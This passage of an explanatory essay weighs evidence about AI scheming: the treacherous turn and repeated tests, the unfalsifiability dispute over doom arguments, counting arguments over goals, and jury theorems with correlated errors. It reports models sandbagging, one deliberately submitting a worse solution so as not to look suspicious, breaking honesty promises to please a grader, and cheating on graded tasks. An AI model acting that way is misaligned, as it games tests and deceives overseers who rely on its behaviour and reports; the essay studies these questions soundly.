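But the 95% could also arise because 19 out of 20 deceptive systems see through the test every time and the other one never does. If each benign system also either always passes or always fails, the first round removes every system that the test will ever remove. After a hundred rounds, 475 deceptive systems and 495 benign ones still pass, so the chance that a passing system is deceptive is still 49%. The later passes add no evidence because they have the same cause as the first, just as the people who search only the boxes by the attic door all miss the ring for the same reason.

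The treacherous turn is closer to the second case. An AI that has decided to behave well until it is powerful follows that one policy in every test. Testers learn more from a different kind of test, on which the same deception might not work. They could examine the system's internal activity as well as its answers, or change what it believes about who is judging it. Bostrom warns that a capable enough AI would expect surveillance and adjust its thinking, so even these tests might eventually fail for the same reason.

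### What weaker systems can show

If a system isn't clever enough to deceive its testers, its good behaviour is good evidence about that system, but developers also want to know about the more capable systems that come later.

Yudkowsky thinks they will learn little about these. His dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) sketches five stages, which one of the characters admits are very simplified:

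1. AIs seem compliant and are not capable enough to consider seriously whether to wipe people out.
2. They sometimes talk about doing so, without any deep drive behind the talk, and companies train them to stop.
3. They have more coherent goals, and training can still remove some of those goals, or at least stop the AIs from mentioning them.
4. They know what people want to see and show it to them, so training no longer reaches their real goals.
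5. They calculate that they would win, and act.

If this is right, good behaviour at the first stage is weak evidence about how an AI will behave at the fifth, and good behaviour at the fourth is almost no evidence at all. But the sequence also implies that there will be warning signs along the way, because AIs at the second and third stages say alarming things, and an AI that has only just learned to hide its goals would probably do it badly.

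Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's training methods tend to produce deceptive systems. If they do, there is a 60% chance that someone would catch a clumsy deceiver before a skilful one appeared. If they don't, there is still a 5% chance of a false alarm. Catching none would then lower the 50% to about 30%. The 60% should be lower if AI improves less gradually, because a sudden jump in ability could skip the clumsy stage. It should also be lower if companies train away the visible signs of deception, as Yudkowsky's characters complain they do.

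### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the broader accusation that Yudkowsky and Soares's case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unfalsifiable. They mean that no observation could count against it, or at least none that anyone could make in time. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that its work will destroy the world.

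They think a prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence, and that such a theory should make testable predictions about earlier systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof. In the book's main chapter on why AIs would have the wrong goals, they found a conversation between imaginary aliens, a story about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research.

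Barnett and colleagues argue that the evidence we have counts against the idea that AIs want to kill everybody. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this because developers repeatedly trained the models until they said friendly things, so friendly words reveal little about what is happening inside the models. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could use this argument against anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies could have many motives, including poisoning the office, but without specific evidence of a plot we rightly ignore that possibility.

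They conclude that the method is closer to theology than to science. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares build long chains of abstract reasoning about an ultrapowerful being that doesn't exist, explain their concepts through parables, and reach a conclusion about the end of the world. By "theology" they mean more than that the method is wrong or sounds religious. They would not call belief in a flat earth theological, for example, because it at least starts from observations. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models and have always decided afterwards that the results fit their theory.

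Danaher's comparison is narrower and friendlier. He says he writes from sympathy, examines a single inference, and thinks legitimate concerns about AI can easily survive his criticism. The inference's likeness to theology doesn't settle whether it is good. A patient who rightly worries about invisible viruses on a needle reasons just as a sceptical theist does.

The cookie example works because we know a lot about coworkers. Poisoners are extremely rare, and hardly anyone bakes because an employer rewarded them thousands of times for seeming generous. We don't have a similar record for AIs, so assuming that their friendliness means what a colleague's does would be projection. But Barnett and colleagues are right that the possibility of a hidden motive doesn't make one likely. If friendly behaviour is weak evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares need another reason to think that hidden motives are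 probable. In the passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares give a counting argument that most of the goals that could produce friendly role-playing would turn out badly.

### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky's dialogue, written more than a year before the essay, already answers people who cry "Unfalsifiable!" A salesman for an investment scheme points out that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it. He calls this pure observation and dismisses any talk of fraud as theory. His opponent replies that predicting future payments from past ones also takes a theory, since the payments so far could have come from wise investing or from new investors' money. When the opponent can't say whether the scheme will collapse within two years, the salesman declares the suspicion of fraud unfalsifiable.

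Yudkowsky also gives a simpler example. You say that a coin always lands heads, and I say that it is fair. If it is fair, a single toss has a 50% chance of proving you wrong. No single toss could prove me wrong, yet my claim is the better guess about a coin from the street. Being easy to refute is convenient, but it doesn't make a claim more likely to be true.

This is a good reply to the salesman, but his argument is cruder than that of Barnett and colleagues. They ask what the theory predicts, without objecting to theory as such. Even the theory that a coin is fair predicts that 100 tosses will give between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time. We also know to suspect a scheme with such high returns because many earlier ones have collapsed, whereas nobody has a record of AIs that behaved well until they became powerful. The story shows that a record of good behaviour can be nearly worthless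 as evidence, but it doesn't show whether this is true of the record of today's AIs.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. objects to the argument from everyday use. S.K. argues that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If so, we should expect no attempts whether or not the models are friendly, and the absence of attempts is hardly evidence that they are. This objection is strong for models that can judge their own chances, but weaker for the rest. Current models do plenty of things that have no chance of working, so a hostile model with poor judgment might well have tried something.

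In a comment on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader defends structural arguments, which reason from how a system works instead of from what it has done. The reader sees good reasons to think that the dangerous behaviour won't appear, or will be trivial to counter, until systems are very capable. If we can describe a way for a model to deceive the people training it, and current models can't yet do it, that is a reason to worry about later ones. The reader therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask for empirical evidence of behaviour that the argument predicts only for the future.

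Structural arguments are often good evidence. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a 50-tonne lorry, even if it has safely carried ten-tonne lorries every day for years. But that calculation relies on a theory that people have tested on many other bridges and materials. The argument about superintelligence has premises that need support, and doubt about each one lowers the chance that all of them are true. If an argument needs five independent premises and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

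A 33% chance of catastrophe would justify serious concern, so the defence of structural arguments may be enough for the commenter's purpose, but that defence doesn't support the near certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

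### What the two theories predict about present systems

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some existing systems as evidence. The supplement to their book lists six kinds of incident, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this is just what one would expect if AIs have alien drives, and not if it were easy to make AIs nice. By using the incidents as evidence, they accept that the absence of such incidents would have counted at least a little against their theory, so it isn't strictly unfalsifiable.

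Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is human behaviour, since people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler. S.K. replies that almost no ordinary person, told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, would respond as Grok did. A likelihood ratio compares particular hypotheses, so the strength of this evidence depends on which ones we compare. The incidents are good evidence against the idea that AIs are easy to make nice, but much weaker evidence about whether their drives are alien or human, because we would expect some bad behaviour either way.

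The theories differ more clearly on whether training gives an AI the aims that its developers intend. Barnett and colleagues say that "you do get what you train for", while Yudkowsky and Soares expect no simple, predictable relationship between the two. (Each side supports its view with an analogy, to human learning or to evolution.)

Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what the developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) measures the second tendency, which it calls reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish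 them.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to either break an explicit promise to be honest or leave the task unfinished. The researchers trained the copies instead of only instructing them, partly because models that read about a grader's preferences in a prompt may recognise a test and act accordingly.

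The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On a set of coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied.

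A tester who saw only the copy that expected a reward for honesty would have seen it keep its word 91% of the time. That good behaviour was real, but it depended heavily on what the model thought would score well. Højmark and colleagues point out that high scores on alignment tests therefore can't show whether a model will behave well when oversight is missing or flawed.

Each side can claim some support from this result. The late version did not reliably do what its developers wanted, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But it learned to satisfy a grader, which is what training rewarded, so in a sense the developers got what they trained for. Barnett and colleagues already count reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, among the most plausible risks of AI. Reward-seeking is also not very alien, since many students study only what will be on the exam.

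The result is weaker evidence about the treacherous turn, because the measurement doesn't show whether a model seeks a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to some other end, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The figures also don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, because the versions in the study had no safety training. A much more capable system might not believe the invented documents.

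There is some direct evidence of concealment in present systems. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a small example of the underperformance that Bostrom described in 2014, and the model concealed it badly enough for people to find out. The case shows that weaker systems can provide evidence about deception before skilful deceivers exist, though it doesn't show that the model had any long-term plan.

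## Spreading probability evenly over unknown goals

Yudkowsky and Soares expect hidden motives because, they argue, most of the goals that could lie behind friendly role-playing would turn out badly. This is a counting argument, which concludes that an outcome is likely because more of the possibilities lead to it. That conclusion requires a rule for assigning a probability to each possibility. The usual rule is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another.

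The principle works for dice. We have no reason to expect one face of a die more than another, and each comes up about a sixth of the time. But as Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, manufacturers make dice to behave this way, so dice are no evidence that the principle works in general. Even with dice, it works only if we divide the outcomes the right way. If we spread probability evenly over all the angles at which a die could land, we would expect it to land tilted nearly every time. If we divide the outcomes into "six" and "not six", we get a 50% chance of a six.

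### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous example of this problem in 1889. Draw a circle, and inside it an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Here are three ways to work it out:

- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The three corners divide the circle into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point is on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
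- Pick a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. A side of the triangle crosses its radius halfway out, so the chord is longer if the point is in the inner half. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer if the point is less than half a radius from the centre. That region has a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

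All three calculations are correct, but each spreads probability evenly over something different. The question has a single answer only if we know how the chords are drawn, and "at random" doesn't tell us that. Averaging the three results, which gives about 36%, doesn't solve the problem, because it applies the principle of indifference to the list of methods, and adding a fourth method could change the average.

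The three methods do agree about some things. The chance that a chord is at least 99% as long as the diameter is about 9% if we pick two points on the circle, 14% if we pick a point on a radius, and 2% if we pick a midpoint. So such a long chord seems unlikely, unless the person drawing the chords prefers long ones and, for example, draws every chord through the centre.

### Counting schemers

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines a counting argument about AI goals. A schemer, in the report's sense, is an AI that behaves well during training because this will help it or other AIs to gain power later. The training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's internal numbers in order to improve its score. Carlsmith states the argument roughly as follows:

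1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If training rewards collecting gold coins, for example, the AI has to want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can score well with a very wide range of long-term goals, because good behaviour now helps it to pursue any of them later.
3. So more of the possible AIs that score well are schemers than are not.
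4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that behaving well in training would help an AI achieve its goals later. If that is true, an AI that wanted to count sand and an AI that wanted to fill the sea with ink would both collect coins diligently during training.

People sometimes argue more simply that most possible goals are bad, so an AI will probably get a bad one. The same reasoning would show that nobody can build a car, because most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but engineers don't arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith's version partly allows for this by counting only AIs that score well. However, training may also favour some of these high scorers over others.

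Carlsmith illustrates how much this could matter with an invented ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals to each non-scheming goal. If one step of training can halve the number of remaining possible goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that ratio. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

For this reason he is wary of what he calls the strict counting argument, which goes straight from the third statement to the fourth by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring AIs. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know what he prefers, the number of restaurants of each kind is only a rough guide to where he ate.

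Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. The number of ways still matters. Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that an AI behaves well because it wants its developers to get a raise, since only one odd goal leads to it.

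In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for AIs that pursue goals and understand their own situation. He describes this number as a balance between two feelings. Goals that would lead to scheming seem alarmingly common, but when he imagines a real model that scores well, "it is scheming" seems like a very specific explanation, with several parts that all have to be true. He admits that the hazy counting argument is informal, and that he may find it persuasive partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. So the 25% is a personal judgment that nobody could derive from counting possible goals.

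### The same argument about memorising

Belrose and Pope replied with a parody of the counting argument. Some neural networks overfit, meaning they memorise their training examples without learning the pattern behind them. Far more possible networks memorise than learn the pattern, because a network that memorises can give any answers to new questions, while one that has learned the pattern must give particular answers. By the same logic as the counting argument, training should nearly always produce networks that memorise.

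They apply this to a 2022 experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions, or ways of assigning an answer to every problem, is 19,999 to the power of 100 million. That number has about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems, and 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions get all 992 right. Trained networks do get new problems right. But if every function that fits the training problems were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new problem right. The share of those functions that get more than half of the new problems right is so small that high-precision software rounds it to zero.

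Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that scored 98% on new examples. Larger networks can represent more of these bad functions than smaller ones, yet they usually do better on new examples.

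The success of trained networks is a decisive objection to the strict argument. If all the functions that fit the training examples were equally likely, we couldn't use the examples to predict how a network would answer a new question, and nobody could train a useful one. Gradient descent must therefore favor some of these functions over others.

Belrose and Pope also conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody doesn't support that, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one. To go from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1%, we would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1/333. They briefly offer some evidence. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign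 that it can get away with something. That may count against scheming, but an agent can also change its behaviour sharply while its goal stays the same, as when a burglar waits outside a house until the lights go out.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that the parody counts functions when it should count programs. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he considers a program that has to fit points on a straight line. Only one function is that line, but many programs compute it, because one can add any amount of irrelevant code to a short one.

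The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Among programs that are 100 bits long, if drawing the line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs draw it. If storing every point separately takes 60 bits, only 40 are left, so 2⁴⁰ programs memorise the points. Those 2⁴⁰ programs may all do different things away from the points, so they may compute up to 2⁴⁰ different functions, while the line is only one function. Functions that memorise the points therefore outnumber the line by up to about a trillion to one, even though programs that draw the line outnumber programs that memorise by about the same ratio.

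So a counting argument doesn't have to predict overfitting. Programs that can be short get more of the probability, which fits the fact that networks find simple patterns. One of the essay's two authors replied that this reasoning concerns idealised computers and that there is no reason to expect it to apply to neural networks. Counting can still work, but only once we choose what to count, just as Bertrand's question has an answer only once we specify a method. We then have to know which kind of count matches what gradient descent does.

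Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argues that counting programs still favours bad goals, because an AI could have a great many goals other than being helpful, and many of them are at least as simple. A critic of counting arguments had earlier pointed to an experiment that Langosco and colleagues reported in 2023. They trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training rounds, the AI learned to look for it, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those rounds.

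Byrnes thinks this is because the game-playing AI was incapable of scheming. When the coin was moved, an AI whose only goal was to go right went the wrong way, which exposed the mistake. A schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin wouldn't expose it. If Byrnes is right, more varied training can remove many mistaken goals from an AI that is too weak to scheme, but may not remove them from one that can. Byrnes agrees that counting arguments are negligible evidence of danger if we have other reasons to think scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

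### Whether goals are basic

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks we can save the principle of indifference by restricting it. In *Paradox Lost*, which Belrose and Pope quote, he says that if one variable explains another, we should work out the probabilities of the second from those of the first, and that we can spread probability evenly only over the first.

A puzzle that goes back to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows what the restriction does. Suppose a factory makes metal cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we want to know the chance that a cube's side is less than 1 cm. The answer is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over lengths, but 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimetres. To choose between these answers, Huemer would ask how the factory works. If the workers set a length on a cutting machine, the length explains the volume, and we should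 start from lengths. If they pour a measured amount of metal into an adjustable mould, we should start from volumes.

Huemer's restriction could help defend the argument about schemers against the parody. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, the restriction lets us spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and the parody counts behaviours. Belrose and Pope don't accept the restriction, but they try to answer this defence by denying that goals are basic. They reject the idea that an AI has a "goal slot", whose contents one could swap while the machinery for achieving goals stayed the same. Such machinery would be inefficient, because the AI would have to keep information that was useful only for goals it didn't have. They expect training to produce a collection of habits that different situations trigger. On this view, "goals" are a label people later apply to some patterns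 of behaviour.

They add that even an AI with an explicit target inside it might not pursue that target in any general way. Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. If it considered enough plans, they would expect it to pick one that exploits flaws in the estimates, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than one that blackmails the hospital into cancelling all surgery. This is plausible, but the failure they describe would still leave patients without their operations.

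Carlsmith is not convinced that AIs would have goals only in a loose sense. He gives the example of buying a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there, with an explicit idea of that goal and of how the ticket helps. He argues that if AIs become as strategic as people, their goals will explain their behaviour in the same way. But he agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if their goals were that loose.

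Settling this dispute would not give us a probability. Even if goals are basic, Huemer's restriction doesn't determine how to list them. "Counting sand" could be one goal or a separate goal for every beach. If goals are not basic, we should start from the training data, the scoring and the network's starting state, which produce them. We know quite a lot about those, so we would not need to spread probability evenly.

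### Whether the fear of overfitting was reasonable

Carlsmith also defends the hazy argument against the parody. He imagines that Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and that this is all we know. It seems reasonable to assign a high probability to Bob eating at a Chinese restaurant. Then we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have wrongly led us to expect the cinema, but that mistake is little evidence about where he eats.

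Carlsmith also thinks it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before the evidence came in, as many experts did. Belrose and Pope themselves cite a popular 2006 textbook that illustrates the danger with curves that pass through every data point but are wildly wrong in between. Carlsmith thinks the later success of neural networks would count against scheming if we knew what the networks that training favours have in common, and knew that schemers lack it, but it isn't clear that schemers do lack it. If training favours networks that treat new situations like old ones, it might favour a schemer too, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

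The parody counts more against the strict argument than the hazy one. Anyone who used the strict argument would have given the success of neural networks a probability of practically zero, and should stop using it. With the hazy argument, they might have put the chance of overfitting at 50%, and being wrong once at those odds is not a serious failure. But because the hazy argument is so modest, it only gives us a reason not to dismiss scheming. We can't use it to decide whether "substantial weight" means 5% or 50%.

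### Are friendly goals rare however we count?

In 2026 critics of counting arguments were still using Bertrand's puzzle against them. Some defenders replied that the puzzle matters little here because, although different ways of listing an AI's possible goals give different numbers, friendly goals are rare on almost every list unless we deliberately build friendliness in. Similarly, very long chords are unlikely by all three of Bertrand's methods.

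The reply works well for an AI that somebody picked at random, but it is much weaker for one that people trained. Critics gave the example of animals. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, however we count the sequences. But many of the clever animals that exist have legs, because legs were useful and natural selection favoured them. Developers also select AIs for being pleasant and useful to people. We need to know whether this selection produces goals that stay friendly when the AI has more power, and we can't learn that by counting possible goals.

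### Studying the selection process

Recent experiments show that what an AI learns from one task affects its behaviour elsewhere in ways that an even spread over functions would not predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes two. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained an AI to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly in general, such as by suggesting that a bored user try taking expired medicines. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated readily on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers made it look as if a grader would score the answer.

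In both experiments the bad behaviour spread in a recognisable pattern, but the two patterns were different. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a small amount of good training will spread widely, but it also means we can't yet predict how far a particular trait will spread.

Some researchers are trying to predict this from the selection process. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a model in which the final probability of a pattern of thinking depends on how likely it was to begin with and how much it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A count of goals could at most help estimate the starting probability.

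*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how selection changes a trait in a population. In its simplest form, which leaves out any change other than selection:

change in a trait's average = covariance between the trait and success ÷ average success

The covariance is positive if the trait and success tend to go together. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and ten of them flatter the user. The grader rewards only correct answers, which include eight of the ten flattering ones and 45 of the other 90. If the model's next answers resemble the 53 that earned a reward, about 15% of them (8 in 53) will be flattering. The equation gives the same result. The covariance is 0.027, and dividing it by 0.53, the fraction of answers rewarded, gives a rise of about five percentage points.

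Nobody rewarded flattery in this example, but it became more common because it was correlated with being correct. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports the same pattern in a simple simulation, in which a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it was correlated with good performance and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that never appeared could not change. The calculation doesn't include the number of possible ways to flatter someone.

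In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test claims they have so far mostly argued about in words. A related essay, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

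An invented example shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose training has 40 rounds, each round doubles the strength of whatever led to reward, and reward-seeking starts out a million times weaker than the habits that suit particular tasks. If every round uses the same kind of task, reward-seeking and the habit for that task both double 40 times, so reward-seeking stays a million times weaker. If the rounds are split evenly among four kinds of task, reward-seeking still doubles 40 times, but each habit doubles only ten times. Reward-seeking then grows 2³⁰ times as much as each habit, or about a billion times, and ends up about a thousand times stronger.

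*Physics of RL* finds something similar in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate by the end even if it is very unlikely at the start. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning for the same reason, since paying attention to the grader brings high scores under almost any scoring rule. In their tests of o3, later versions sided with the grader more, which fits this expectation, but the tests followed only one training run.

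These arguments also involve counting, but they count the training tasks on which a trait succeeds, and researchers can check that number. They don't yet give a probability of scheming. Reward-seeking is a different trait from scheming, since an AI that cares only about its score has no plan for after training. The toy model also depends on its assumptions about how reward strengthens each trait.

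### What ignorance supports

If we knew nothing about how training selects goals, we could not calculate the probability that an AI will be a schemer. Spreading probability evenly over "schemer" and "not a schemer" gives 50%, but if we divide the schemers into those who want sand and those who want ink, it gives 67%. So 50% is not a neutral way to express our ignorance, and ignorance doesn't support 0.1% either.

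Spreading probability evenly can be reasonable even when we don't know the selection process. Carlsmith gives the example of a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Nobody designed the town to pick murderers at random, but it still seems sensible to start with a probability of around 1 in 1,000 for each person. The residents form an obvious list, and we have no equally natural way to divide them that would give a very different answer, whereas we have no such list of an AI's possible goals.

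Ignorance does support a wide range of probabilities, which is often enough to act on. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the harm from a scheming AI, and would cost 1% as much as that harm. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of scheming is above 1%, so someone whose range runs from 5% to 50% should take it. Someone whose range runs from 0.1% to 50% can't decide so easily, and refusing to name a number won't help, because the developer will either take the precaution or not. That person has a good reason to find out how often signs of scheming appear early in training, and whether further training makes them more common.

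## When agreement among many people is evidence

Someone who can't work out how likely an AI is to become a schemer can ask what other people think. If a large majority gives the same answer, that seems to be evidence, and in 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved that under certain conditions it is. His jury theorem covers a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It has two conditions:

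- Competence: every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right makes no difference to the probability that another is.

If both hold, the probability that a majority of *n* voters is right (for an odd *n*) is:

P = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum includes every *k* that makes a majority. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time, and this approaches 100% as the group grows.

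If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes the majority even less likely to be right. We can't safely assume that people are right more often than wrong about unfamiliar agents, because people who predict a machine's behavior by analogy with themselves can be wrong more often than right.

The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer. "Would a superintelligence resist being shut down?" presumably has one, but "What should we want from a superintelligence?" may not. Critics often raise this doubt about votes on moral and political questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*.

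### Correlated errors

Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. If a witness lies convincingly, twelve jurors may all convict an innocent person, even if each decides alone. A hot courtroom can also lead them to the same mistake, as can shared concepts and methods.

Suppose jurors are right 60% of the time overall, but the evidence is misleading in a quarter of trials. Each juror is right 70% of the time in an ordinary trial and 30% of the time in a misleading one. A very large jury will get nearly every ordinary trial right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it will be right about 75% of the time, and adding more jurors won't change that. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated" and prove a theorem for cases of this kind, in which large crowds do better than small groups but still make mistakes.

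Condorcet's theorem requires jurors to be both independent and competent, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If we consider only trials with the same evidence, the jurors' remaining mistakes are independent, but the jurors are no longer competent when that evidence is misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why the two conditions almost never hold together in realistic problems.

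There is a simple formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose *n* people each estimate a number, their errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. If one person's error has variance *v*, the error of the group's average has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The average of *m* independent people would have an error with variance v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

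m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

A thousand people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are therefore worth about five independent ones. A million would also be worth about five, because *m* cannot exceed 1 ÷ r. This result, which goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), is exact for averages of estimates but only a rough guide for votes. In the jury example, the correlation is 0.125, so the limit is eight. Seven independent jurors would be right 71% of the time and nine 73%, close to the large jury's 75%.

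Agreement among many people is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Their opinions can be correlated without any shared error, just as two accurate thermometers agree because both are right. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much of their agreement was shared error.

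We can measure shared error only on questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

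Even independent judges could err on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. To check whether difficulty explained the correlation, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors correlated almost as strongly as those of models from the same company. By the same formula, ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent votes, depending on the set of questions. These figures probably overstate the humans' independence, because a human majority decided which answers were right.

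Agreement among human experts can also be a poor sign of accuracy. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert forecasts whose outcomes were known and found that a panel's level of agreement did not predict its performance.

### Whether a shared way of modelling minds would correlate errors

When people make predictions about a machine by generalizing from themselves, averaging their answers cancels the errors that come from differences between people. It doesn't cancel the error they all share, which comes from the difference between people and the machine. The GPT-4o results from He and colleagues fit this pattern.

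Suppose people predict a machine's choices on a scale from 0 to 100, and each prediction combines an error everyone shares with an independent individual error. Across many questions, the shared error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the individual error one of 20. The correlation between two people's errors is the shared part of the variance, 10² ÷ (10² + 20²), or 0.2. One person is typically off by about 22 points. The average of a thousand people is typically off by about 10, which is about as accurate as the average of five people who are each off by 22 points but share no error.

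If people disagree more, the correlation between their errors falls, but their average does not become more accurate. If the individual error doubles to 40 points, the correlation drops to about 0.06 and the effective number of independent opinions among a thousand people rises from five to about 17. Their average is still off by about 10 points, because each of those 17 opinions is much less accurate. So the variety of opinion about superintelligence doesn't show that people's errors cancel out.

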